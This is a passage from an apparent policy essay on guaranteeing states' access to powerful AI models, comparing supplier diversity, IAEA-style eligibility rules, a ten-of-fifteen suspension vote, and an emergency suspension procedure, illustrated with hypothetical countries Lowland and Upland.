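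Using several suppliers also creates a security risk. More organisations would hold powerful models, and a customer whom one supplier had refused for good reason could go to a less careful one. Common rules on safeguards would reduce that risk, but they would also make it easier for governments to cut off a customer together, particularly under the 2025 draft, where the two countries with the strongest AI companies would sit on the Executive Council. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, so ten model suppliers might still depend on the same chip manufacturer.

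Finally, the guarantee needs a way to decide when to release the model or keep the service running. The IAEA's conditions are a useful starting point because its board wrote them in advance and an official applies them. Their weakness is that a country becomes ineligible while the board is merely considering a problem with that country's inspections. Scher and colleagues' council would give each founding member even more power, since the council could adopt a proposal only if all the founding members agreed.

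Under a stronger rule, access would continue unless enough states voted to stop it. For example, a panel of fifteen countries might need ten votes to suspend the service, so no single country could block or impose a suspension. Lowland would still lose access if it used the model to attack a neighbour and ten countries voted to suspend it, but Upland could not cut it off alone because Lowland's finance minister had proposed a tax on Upland's companies.

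Security officials would object that a panel is too slow when a model is helping someone attack a power grid. The 2025 draft has an emergency procedure that could help. The head of the technical body could tighten some limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. The same official could suspend a dangerous service at once, and the panel would then have a week to confirm the suspension or restore access. In the meantime, Lowland's hospitals could run an older, safer model on their own chips.
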